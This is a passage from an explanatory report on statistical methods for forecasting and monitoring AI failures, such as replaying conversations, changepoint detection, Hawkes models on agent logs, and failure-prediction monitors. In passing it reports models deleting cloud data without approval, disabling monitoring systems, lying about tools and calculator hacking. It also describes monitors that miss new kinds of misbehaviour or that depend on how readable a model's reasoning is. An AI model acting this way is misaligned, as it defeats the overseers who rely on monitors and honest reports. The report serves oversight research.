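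To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated ending and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A weak judge might also fail to tell the endings apart, so comparing failure rates directly is more informative. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own trajectories, its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in real use.

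OpenAI first published results from this method in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model. Its monitor rated the severity of misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, and 0.01% of answers reached level 3 for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The monitor detected 97.6% of known level-3 cases, but that figure comes from only 21 transcripts, each graded ten times. When the researchers removed a category from the monitor's instructions to imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, the monitor rated fewer than half of that category's level-3 cases as level 3. Human reviewers mainly look at levels 3 and 4, so they could miss many failures of a new kind.

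The replays for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted more level-3 behaviour than GPT-5.5 had shown. Such behaviour includes deleting cloud data without approval and disabling monitoring systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports increases of similar size when employees actually used the model. This is good evidence for the method, although the report doesn't treat it as a formal test. This time the judge, which was also a newer model, chose the simulated ending 42% of the time. The lower figure may reflect a better judge, a less realistic simulation, or both.

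### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversation records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the higher failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

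*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on 19 categories. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Replaying WildChat conversations also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to real use, although the original conversations came from models that predate this behaviour.

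The forecasts were worst for the six categories most related to agents, which include lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll say the errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. They also give an average error factor of only 3.6 for all the misalignment categories, most of which are in this group, so the two figures must use different kinds of average. WildChat contains little agent-like work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

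Outside auditors usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error factor for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because grading it requires evidence of how sure the model was.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, and the replay and Petri rankings of those models had a correlation of 0.97. Nobody compared either ranking with the other companies' private data, so the correlation doesn't show that either matches failure rates in real use. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with another OpenAI model barely changed the replay ranking, but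 both judges could have the same bias.

### Failures too rare to replay

Suppose a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations. A developer who replayed a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of seeing one, yet a service with 10 million conversations a day would have about one such failure daily. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 30 million replays for a 95% chance of at least one failure, and the grader would still have to recognise it.

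OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, 200,000 replays would have a 37% chance of containing no cases. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations and correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. That would not help with a failure that depends on a new tool if no past conversation leads the model to use that tool.

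### Use in later releases

The GPT-5.5 system card called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases" in the estimates. By July 2026, the GPT-5.6 system card was using the method to forecast changes from GPT-5.5. It predicted that disallowed content would be about as common overall, but that sexual content would rise by 40% and bad responses about mental health would fall by roughly 40%. OpenAI tested each category at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

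As a check, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. For disallowed content, the median replay error was a factor of 1.2, and the errors were mostly consistent with chance. For misaligned behaviour, the median was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts, however, because it had changed the simulation too much. In April, it forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol but reported no significant change in harassment from GPT-5.5. Most of the sixfold difference must therefore come from changes in the measurement. Freezing the graders makes a forecast testable only if the developer keeps the old version and runs it again after release.

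In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported lower "monitorability" for Astra than for Sol, which generally means its behaviour is harder to infer from its reasoning. The monitor for coding agents relies on that reasoning, so some of the difference in flags may come from failures the monitor missed.

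## Tracking a base rate that changes

In OpenAI's replay study, the typical failure rate varied more from week to week than from model to model. To estimate the current rate, a forecaster therefore has to decide how much of the past data still applies.

### How far back to look

As with direct sampling, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of events. If a system has one incident a month, a four-month window holds about four events, and the relative error is about 50%. A 25-month window reduces the error to 20%, but the developer may have replaced the model several times in that period, in which case the average would partly reflect systems that nobody uses any more.

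The best amount of past data to average depends on how quickly the rate changes. Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting*, studied seven years of monthly outage counts from large machine-learning services. One method forecast each month's count as the average of the counts in the months before it. Over the last six years, a six-month window had the smallest average error, 18% below the error from repeating the previous month's count. In the last two years, when the counts were steadier, a nine-month window worked best, with an error 35% below that from repeating the previous count. Yim found these windows by comparing errors on the test data, so a forecaster wouldn't have known them in advance. However, a five-month window did almost as well as the six-month one over the full period.

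The error of TimesFM, a large pretrained forecasting model, was 1% smaller than that of the best moving average over six years, but 15% larger over the last two. Complex models can do much worse on very short records. In *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025) forecast how often people would report or discuss particular software flaws. With 10 to 15 days of data, a standard seasonal time-series model sometimes predicted negative counts, and its intervals often spanned many orders of magnitude. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy recommend starting with a rolling average or a simple decay curve.

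Exponential discounting replaces the window's sharp cut-off with weights that shrink with age:

rate = Σ (w^age × incidents) / Σ (w^age × exposure)

Here w is between 0 and 1. If four quarters with equal exposure had 6, 4, 2 and 1 incidents, oldest first, the plain average is 3.25 a quarter. With w = 0.5, the quarters get weights of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The weighted incidents sum to 3.75 and the weights to 1.875, so the estimate is 2.0 a quarter. The relative error rises from about 28% to 36% because the estimate now depends mostly on the last few incidents.

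Discounting still involves a trade-off between noise and outdated data. If the incident rate is constant, monthly weights with w = 0.9 give the same random error as a plain 19-month window, and the average age of the data is nine months in both cases. The practical advantage of discounting is that old incidents lose weight gradually, so the estimate doesn't jump as it does when an incident drops out of a window.

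### Rates that follow a curve

If the rate changes smoothly, a forecaster can model the change directly. A Poisson process with a time-varying rate λ(t) has

expected incidents between times s and t = area under λ from s to t

and the count still follows a Poisson distribution with that mean. A common version lets the rate rise or fall by a constant percentage each month:

expected incidents in month t = exposure × exp(α + βt)

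Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, fitted this model to 479 disengagements, cases where a driverless car left autonomous mode, during tests on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. For Waymo, β was −0.021, meaning that disengagements per mile fell by about 2% a month. The standard error was 0.011 under the Poisson assumption, so the decline was almost statistically significant. But Waymo's counts varied about twice as much as a Poisson model allows. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 0.016, making the data consistent with anything from a 47% fall per year to a 13% rise. The declines for Cruise and Pony AI remained after the same correction.

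Reliability-growth models explain a falling rate by the removal of faults. Yim reviews several, including these three:

| Model | Failure rate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | φ × (K − faults fixed so far) | K equally troublesome faults, with a perfect fix after each failure |
| Goel–Okumoto | a × b × exp(−bt) | The expected total number of failures is finite and equals a |
| Musa–Okumoto | λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θt) | Later fixes help less, and the total has no limit |

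The choice of curve matters when the forecaster extrapolates. For example, a system might start at two failures a month and have 14 in its first year. A Goel–Okumoto curve with a = 20 and b = 0.1 fits this record and predicts 4.2 failures in the second year. A Musa–Okumoto curve with the same starting rate and first-year total predicts 6.9.

A good fit to the Goel–Okumoto curve isn't evidence that fixes are working. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the same curve for the chance that a language-model agent finishes a task within a given number of steps, when failures are rare and nobody repairs anything.

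These models assume no new faults arrive, but developers of online services add and remove faults with every update. In Yim's record, outages rose in some periods and fell or stayed level in others, which a steadily declining curve can't reproduce. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues suggest treating retraining and tighter permissions as repairs and comparing failures before and after each one, which can reveal repairs that made the system worse.

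### Finding the date of a change

When a rate shifts abruptly, the forecaster should give little or no weight to data from before the shift. Penalised segmentation looks back over a whole series and divides it into segments that each have a constant rate. It chooses the division that minimises

total cost = sum of segment costs + β × number of changepoints

where β is now a penalty instead of a trend. The usual segment cost is −2 times the log-likelihood. For a Poisson segment with k incidents in n months, this is −2k × ln(k/n), plus terms that add up to the same amount for every division.

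A series with 6 incidents in one year and 12 in the next has a cost of −36 × ln(0.75), or 10.36, when treated as one segment. Splitting it between the years lowers the cost by 2.04, to 8.32 + 0. The algorithm accepts the split only if this reduction exceeds the penalty β. Two standard penalties for each added parameter are 2 (Akaike's criterion) and ln(number of observations) (the Bayesian criterion, here 3.2). If the new rate counts as the only added parameter, the split just passes Akaike's criterion and fails the Bayesian one. With the same two rates, the series would need about 23 months on each side of the change to pass both.

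With a low penalty, the algorithm can report chance clusters as changepoints. Even at a single date chosen in advance, chance alone produces a saving above 2 about 16% of the time, and searching every date makes a false changepoint more likely. A high penalty merges periods that really differ. An analyst should therefore show which changepoints remain across a range of penalties.

Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, introduced a fast exact search called PELT. If F(t) is the lowest cost for the first t observations, then

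F(t) = minimum over s < t of [F(s) + cost of the segment from s + 1 to t + β]

With this likelihood cost, PELT permanently discards a candidate date s once F(s) plus the cost of the segment from s + 1 to t is at least F(t), because a later changepoint will then always do at least as well. This pruning matters for long series such as genomes, but it matters little for a decade of monthly incident counts, which has only 120 points. PELT is useful here because it finds the true minimum, which the popular shortcut of repeatedly splitting the series in two doesn't guarantee.

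For a forecast that updates every month, Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the *run length*, the time since the last change. The forecaster keeps a probability for every possible run length r and updates it after each new count:

weight of run length r + 1 = P(r) × P(new count given run r) × (1 − H)

weight of run length 0 = sum over all r of P(r) × P(new count given run r) × H

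Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities. H is the assumed chance of a change in any month. The forecast averages over all run lengths, so it doesn't depend on choosing a single date for the last change.

Suppose six incidents occur in a year with a constant rate, followed by three in each of the next two months. Let H be 1/24, and let the prior for the rate in each new run be a gamma distribution with a mean of one incident a month. After the first of these months, the probability that the rate changed just before it is 13%. After the second, the probability that the rate changed in those two months is 43%, and the forecast for the next month has risen from about 0.6 incidents to 1.5. The average over all 14 months is only 0.86 incidents a month.

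Adams and MacKay applied the method to coal-mine explosions between 1851 and 1962 that each killed at least ten men, and assumed an average of 1,000 weeks between changes in the rate. That would be far too long for AI systems with several releases a year. A forecaster can also raise H in the months when the developer releases a model.

### When a series returns to an earlier state

After each change, these methods estimate the new rate from scratch. That wastes information if the system alternates between a few familiar conditions, such as ordinary use and waves of attacks. A hidden Markov model gives each condition, or *state*, its own incident rate and specifies the chance of moving between states each month. The forecaster doesn't observe the state and infers it from the counts:

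P(state j now) ∝ P(new count given state j) × Σ P(state i last month) × P(move from i to j)

As *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) notes, the run-length update is essentially the same calculation.

Suppose incidents average 0.5 a month in a quiet state and 2 a month in an elevated state, with a 5% monthly chance of moving from quiet to elevated and a 25% chance of moving back. If the system was certainly quiet last month, three incidents this month raise the probability of the elevated state to 43%, and three more next month raise it to 89%. The model reacts faster than the run-length method did because the incident rate for the elevated state is set in advance. It will wrongly classify a new kind of failure as one of its two existing states.

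Abraham and colleagues chose a hidden Markov model for driverless-car incidents, which surged and subsided, and PELT for deepfake incidents, which rose and stayed high. They gave the driverless-car model six states to match the six phases of their framework, because the incident counts were too sparse to determine the number of states.

### How long detection takes

No algorithm can detect a change before enough incidents have occurred. In the table, the rate doubles from 0.5 to 1 incident a month, and the alarm thresholds keep the false-alarm rate near 4%.

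| Months since the change | Expected incidents, old and new rate | Alarm at | False alarms | Doublings caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 and 6 | 7 or more | 3% | 39% |
| 12 | 6 and 12 | 11 or more | 4% | 65% |
| 24 | 12 and 24 | 19 or more | 4% | 87% |

After a full year, the alarm still misses a third of doublings, even though the calculation assumes that the analyst knows the old rate and the date of the change. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the old rate too. If there were six incidents in the year before a suspected change and twelve in the year after, the evidence for a change would be weak, because 18 incidents would split at least this unevenly in favour of the second year 12% of the time even if the rate had stayed the same.

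When the date is unknown, the analyst needs a rule that can raise an alarm at any time. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes such rules in a general form:

alarm time = first t at which W(data up to t) > b

A higher threshold b gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. A common choice for W is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. To detect this doubling, CUSUM adds ln 2 (0.69) for each incident, subtracts 0.5 for each month, and resets to zero whenever it would become negative. With b = 3, it takes about a year on average to detect the doubling and gives a false alarm roughly once every ten to fifteen years.

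The delay depends mainly on how often incidents occur. If the rate went from 5 to 10 a month instead, a year's worth of evidence would arrive in about five weeks. Monitoring a more common precursor, such as blocked attempts at a forbidden action, therefore helps if its rate moves with the rate of the serious failure.

### Monitoring language models

A model can also change without notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. An outsider who pooled the results would have averaged the behaviour of two different systems.

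Outsiders can check whether a model has been replaced instead of waiting for failures. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports daily checks of 53 online model services over 23 days. The method first collected 50 reference answers to each of up to five chosen prompts, then compared three new answers a day with them. It detected that a provider was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a larger one, which the provider's public changelog confirmed. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per service a year. A forecaster can use such an alarm to decide when to stop trusting the old base rate, but not to determine whether the new one is higher.

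Gradual decline is harder to catch. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested alarms for reasoning that deteriorates during a long conversation. In one replay, with the chance of any false alarm held to 5%, the best detector caught 6.7% of the changes. In another test, a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A different rule caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised alarms in 6 of 12 stable Llama conversations and 3 of 12 stable Gemma conversations. One major difficulty was that the decline began with the first turn, which left no healthy period to use as a baseline. Developers face the same problem if they start logging only after a model's release.

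### Intervals that adapt to their own errors

Another approach keeps the forecasting model unchanged and adjusts the interval around its forecasts. *Conformal prediction* sets this interval from past errors. If 90% of past forecasts were within five incidents of the outcome, the next interval is the new forecast plus or minus five. It covers the outcome about 90% of the time if past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, but drift breaks this condition.

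Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the interval after every outcome:

α(next) = α(now) + γ × (α − miss)

Here α is the target miss rate, α(now) is the miss rate used to set the current interval, and miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With a 10% target and a step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers α(now) by 0.0045, which widens later intervals, and each success raises it by 0.0005. A larger γ adapts faster but makes the intervals fluctuate more.

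They prove that, for any sequence of outcomes and however the process drifts, the average miss rate over T forecasts differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T × γ)

where α₁ is the starting value. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T. Gibbs and Candès demonstrated the method on daily stock-market volatility, where T runs into the thousands. With monthly incident forecasts, the bound permits a miss rate of 100% for almost 17 years. Raising γ to 0.05 brings the bound down to 16 percentage points after ten years. Actual performance may be much better, but the guarantee doesn't promise it.

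The guarantee also holds only on average over the stream of forecasts, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as weaker than the usual guarantee. If a severe incident happens once in ten years, an interval that contains only zero every month is right in 119 of 120 months, a coverage of 99.2%, but misses the incident. A forecaster who needs to know whether next month is dangerous has to estimate the probability of an incident in that month.

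### Releases with new abilities

Drift methods need some outcomes under the new conditions before they can adjust. When a release adds a tool, such as access to a user's email, the existing record includes no use of that tool. Pan and colleagues argue that reliability evidence expires when the model, its data sources or its tools change, and that developers should retest every affected part.

The forecaster can separate familiar use from new use:

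expected failures = old-use rate × old-use exposure + new-use rate × new-use exposure

Suppose a release will handle 900,000 familiar requests and 100,000 runs with the new tool. Past data suggest that familiar requests fail once in 100,000, so they would contribute 9 expected failures if the new model handles them as the old one did. If a limited trial of 3,000 tool runs shows no failures, the rule of three puts the tool's failure rate below one in 1,000, so the tool runs could contribute up to 100 expected failures. Expanding the trial to 30,000 runs with no failures would lower that limit to 10. A staged release would therefore narrow the estimated total much more than additional data on familiar requests.

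An analyst could instead assume that the new tool will fail about as often as earlier tools did when they were new. This kind of partial pooling needs several comparable launches, and few developers have them. The trial's users may also be more careful than the public, in which case even the bound of one in 1,000 is too low.

### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A useful warning may lead someone to remove the danger. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a data leak next quarter, and the developer responds by restricting the agent's permissions. If no leak follows, we can't tell from that alone whether the forecast was right about the unrestricted agent or the danger never existed.

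The forecaster can avoid some of this confusion by stating separate probabilities:

P(leak) = P(fix) × P(leak with fix) + P(no fix) × P(leak without fix)

If the fix would cut the chance to 3% and the developer is 80% likely to make it, the overall forecast is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 30%, or 8.4%. Forecasters can check the 8.4% directly against outcomes. They can check the 30% chance without the fix only in cases where nobody acted, and those cases aren't typical, because developers are more likely to ignore warnings they find implausible.

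Responses to incidents also distort the data for later forecasts. Abraham and colleagues describe how recorded driverless-car incidents surged after the fatal crashes of 2016 and 2018 and returned to their earlier level within 6 to 12 months. Uber suspended its whole programme in 2018, which reduced exposure, so some of the later decline is not evidence that cars became safer. A model trained on such a record could learn to expect a decline in incidents after any severe crash, even one to which nobody responds.

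A controlled comparison can separate the forecast's error from the effect of the fix. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the developer can introduce the fix for a random half of users first and compare the two groups over the same weeks. If not, the developer can replay the same requests in isolation with and without the fix. Either way, someone has to record the forecast, the date and the response before the outcome is known.

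## Predicting the next failure from step-by-step agent logs

An agent's log lists every action in order, usually with a time. Unlike a weekly total, it shows whether five errors occurred in five separate sessions or within three minutes of a single session. It also shows what the agent was working on and the minor mistakes it made before a serious one. A forecaster can use this detail to estimate the risk in the next few minutes of a particular session instead of an average rate for the whole system.

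*AgentLogs* (2026) is a public dataset of 635,886 sessions in which coding agents worked on projects hosted on GitHub. About five minutes into one session, the agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although its earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it wrongly reported that a setup step was missing from code it had already inspected. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) call the failed attempt an action error and the false report a state error. They tested whether earlier errors help predict later ones.

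### The Hawkes process

In a Poisson model, an error doesn't change the risk of another. In a Hawkes process it does. The classical form adds a temporary increase to the rate after every error:

rate now = μ + sum over past errors of α × exp(−β × time since that error)

Here μ is the baseline rate, α is the jump after an error, and β sets how quickly the jump fades.

Suppose the baseline is 0.02 errors a minute, the jump is 0.1, and β is 0.5 a minute. Just after a first error, the rate is 0.12. Two minutes later it is 0.02 + 0.1 × exp(−1), or 0.057, and after ten minutes it is almost back to 0.02. The chance of another error in the first two minutes is 15%, compared with 4% at the baseline rate.

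Each error directly triggers α/β further errors on average, here 0.2. Those trigger 0.04 more, and so on, so every baseline error leads to 1.25 errors in total. The long-run rate is therefore

μ / (1 − α/β) = 0.02 / 0.8 = 0.025 errors a minute

If α/β reached 1, the chains of errors would no longer die out fast enough for the error rate to settle. With two types of error, the model has a separate jump size for each pairing, so an action error can raise the risk of a state error more or less than it raises the risk of another action error.

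### Results on two sets of logs

Yan and colleagues labelled 163 AgentLogs sessions from five software projects and held out the most recent 40% of tasks in each project for testing. They compared a Hawkes-type model with a Poisson model. Both used the project, the kind of AI model and the time since the session began as background information, but only the Hawkes-type model took earlier errors into account.

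The timing score is the sum of the logarithms of the predicted rate at each error, minus the number of errors predicted for the whole session. It is measured in nats, and one nat is a difference of 1 in natural logarithms. In the worked example, if a second error comes two minutes after the first, the Hawkes model scores ln(0.057/0.025), or 0.82 nats, higher on that error than a constant rate of 0.025. If ten minutes pass without a second error, the Hawkes model scores 0.15 nats lower than the constant rate, because it predicted 0.40 errors instead of 0.25.

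The second dataset came from ODCV-Bench, which gives agents multi-step tasks with conflicting goals and constraints. Its transcripts have no timestamps for individual steps, so the researchers predicted whether each decision would fail.

| | AgentLogs | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | 78 sessions | 950 runs, 9,017 decisions |
| Errors or failures | 52 | 270 |
| Gain from error history | 10.0 nats | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions |
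| 90% interval | 3.0 to 17.6 | 1.9 to 7.0 |
| Gain per error or failure | 0.19 nats | 0.14 nats |

A gain of 0.19 nats per error means that the likelihood of the observed record was about 21% higher per error under the model with history. The average failure rate in ODCV-Bench was 3%. If each decision makes one tool call, the published weights imply that one failure raises the chance of failure by about 7 percentage points at the next decision, 4 points at the one after and 2 points at the third.

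The AgentLogs result depends on very little data. Only eight of the 78 test sessions had more than one error, and only 23 of the 52 errors followed an earlier one in the same session. The model fitted 80 history weights across the five projects to 109 training errors, though a penalty kept the weights small.

Yan and colleagues describe both analyses as exploratory. Their AgentLogs labels are provisional, and they excluded sessions they couldn't label completely. They dated each error to when the agent made it, but a supervisor might notice it only later. They had earlier tried other versions of the model and a smaller test set of 26 sessions, on which the timing gain was 1.9 nats with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 6.5. The intervals in the table don't account for this exploration or for wrong labels.

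The fitted models also differ from a classical Hawkes process. The AgentLogs version replaces the single fading jump with four that fade over 0.8 to 3.2 minutes and can have negative weights, so one error can cancel part of another's effect. The model treats a negative total as zero, so past errors never push the rate below the baseline. Because the effects no longer simply add up, the formula for the long-run rate doesn't apply.

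### Why clustering doesn't show that errors cause errors

Suppose half of all sessions have a constant rate of 0.01 errors a minute and the other half, on harder tasks, have 0.09. No error affects any other. The average rate at the start is 0.05, but a session with an error in its first minute is very probably one of the hard ones, so its expected rate is about 0.08. Fitting a Hawkes model to these sessions would therefore give the false result that errors raise the risk of further errors.

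Real records have the same ambiguity. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that edits by a coding agent using GPT-4, a 2023 model, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failed edit may have confused the agent, or the file may have been hard to edit. Selection can also make errors look useful. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 57% of later errors, and 76% of those of the same type. They may have learned from the first recovery, or their tasks may have been easier.

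Timing can help distinguish a hard task from a Hawkes jump, because a hard task raises the risk throughout a session, while a Hawkes jump fades. But a task can have one difficult stretch that produces several errors within a few minutes. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that hidden task difficulty, missing records and changes in how busy the agent is could produce clusters of errors.

The cause of a failure may not matter for a forecast alone, but it matters to an operator deciding whether to restart the agent. A restart removes the effect of earlier errors but doesn't make the task easier.

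### Monitors that recognise hard tasks

Task difficulty also inflates the apparent accuracy of monitors that predict whether an unfinished run will fail. Researchers usually score these monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two coding tasks ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing.

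On 80,036 coding runs, a predictor of this kind scored 0.945 without seeing any of the run it was scoring. Monitors that saw the early steps scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. By the twentieth turn, their score had risen to 0.65 in one dataset but was still about 0.50 in another. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early was worthwhile only with a score of about 0.84 or higher.

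Other monitors may also rely partly on task difficulty. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predict failure from a model's internal activations after the first round of interaction, when the agent has had little opportunity to make mistakes. The predictor in *Divergent Paths* (2026) makes a prediction only once its confidence is high. On two benchmarks, it stopped 45% and 37% of runs early, was right about 84% and 90% of those, and saved 20% and 16% of the steps. These accuracies combine runs of different tasks, so they may partly reflect task difficulty. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that a model's uncertainty partway through long research tasks was of limited use for predicting failure, partly because agents often change approach.

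### Experiments that separate the two explanations

An experimenter can hold the task fixed and vary only the error. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes saving an agent's complete state mid-run, changing only the history it sees, and comparing how the changed and unchanged versions continue. Both versions have the same work left, so the task's difficulty can't explain a difference between them. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the chance of an error at the next step would take about 430 continuations of each version.

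An error can also cause later failures by damaging the files or data the agent works with. To measure the error's total effect, the experimenter has to copy the run just before the error and let it happen in only one copy. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a benchmark in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repair started from correct code, but 36.5% when each started from the code left by earlier repairs.

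The copies also have to match the original run. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own test, restored copies that appeared identical to the original behaved differently in 9 of 24 cases when the rate of random tool failures was low, and in 20 of 24 when it was higher. Saving the position of the random-number generator removed every difference.

Some experimental evidence suggests that errors in the history cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in models' records of earlier steps. Yan and colleagues report that this lowered accuracy on later steps for models of every size tested, but not for versions that reason before answering. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes one possible mechanism: small models tend to repeat a call that has just failed.

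Removing an error from an agent's history can hurt later performance if the error remains in the environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They saved 319 states in which an agent had stored a wrong value, then had another model take over. The new model got 66% of a set of remaining values right with a truthful note about the error, compared with 51% with a neutral note. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the agent storing the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a clean history means low risk.

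Many labelled mistakes also make no measurable difference to the agent's chance of success. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from many points in 47 failed runs, about 331 times per run, to estimate the chance of success from each point. Four AI judges had marked the step where they thought each run first went wrong. For 66% of their labels, the estimated chance of success did not drop at the marked step.

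Repeated runs offer an easier but less direct test of whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk per minute is constant within each task, an agent should succeed in both of two runs of a task as often as it succeeds in one run of a task twice as long. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. If both runs succeed more often than this predicts, the risk must rise during at least part of a task, as it would if errors accumulated. Zhao found this pattern for five leading models in an older dataset from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. In a newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the task lengths. Zhao cautions that the pattern could also arise if human working time is only a rough measure of a task's difficulty.

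### Security alerts and vulnerability reports

Network security teams have far larger logs. Gurjar and Camp (2026), in *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*, analysed 251 million alerts from a university's intrusion-detection system. A Hawkes model, in which each alert temporarily raises the rate of later alerts, fitted a 1% sample best. On the full data, this triggering effect shrank and the alerts looked more like a Poisson process with a smoothly changing rate. Triggering was strongest when the researchers counted alerts over one or two minutes and weakened quickly over longer intervals.

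Gurjar and Camp therefore trained decision trees to predict whether the smoothed alert rate would exceed its 95th percentile within the next 30 minutes. The inputs were the current rate, its recent change and its variability. For critical alerts, *precision* (the share of warnings that were correct) was 94%, and *recall* (the share of positive cases that received a warning) was 93%. The abstract gives an overall accuracy of about 91%, but the results by severity range from 96% to more than 99%. The test also includes minutes when a surge is already under way, which are easy to predict. Gurjar and Camp don't report separate results for surges that hadn't started.

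Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, by contrast, forecast sightings of software flaws with only 10 to 30 days of data for many flaws. Poisson regression, which can't predict negative counts, gave steadier forecasts than their seasonal models, particularly with weekly totals. It still missed sudden drops, and it predicted too many sightings in one test with the latest data withheld. They present graphs for three flaws but no error scores, so we can't tell how much better Poisson regression was. The AgentLogs study has 161 labelled errors, so agent forecasters are much closer to this situation than to having 251 million alerts. Having so little data favours models with few parameters.

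### Classification with very few failures

The monitor for critical alerts was 99.3% accurate. But judging by its precision and recall, only about 5% of the test minutes were positive, so always predicting "no surge" would have been about 95% accurate without giving any warnings.

A monitor's precision falls as failures get rarer. If it catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of other steps, its precision is 83% when one step in 20 fails, but 0.9% when one in 10,000 does.

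Low precision can still be acceptable. If an interruption costs $5 and prevents a failure that would cost $10,000, each alarm from a monitor with 0.9% precision avoids about $90 of damage on average. Recall is harder to establish when there are few failures to test on. A monitor that catches nine of ten test failures has an exact 95% confidence interval for recall from 56% to nearly 100%.

Gary King and Langche Zeng addressed the training of such classifiers in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), using wars as an example. They showed that ordinary logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events in small samples, and they derived a correction. They also recommended keeping every event but only a random sample of the other cases, which saves most of the work of collecting data. The analyst then has to correct the predicted odds:

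true odds = sample odds × [τ / (1 − τ)] × [(1 − s) / s]

where τ is the share of events in the full data and s is their share in the sample.

Suppose a million steps include 100 failures, and an analyst trains a model on those 100 plus 900 other steps. The failure rate is then 0.0001 across all steps (τ) and 0.1 in the training sample (s). If the model predicts a 50% chance of failure for a new step, the sample odds are 1, and the corrected probability is 0.09%.

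### Whether near misses predict serious accidents

Near misses can reveal a change in risk before serious failures do, as long as the two rates move together. The rates are connected by

serious failure rate = near-miss rate × (serious failures / near misses)

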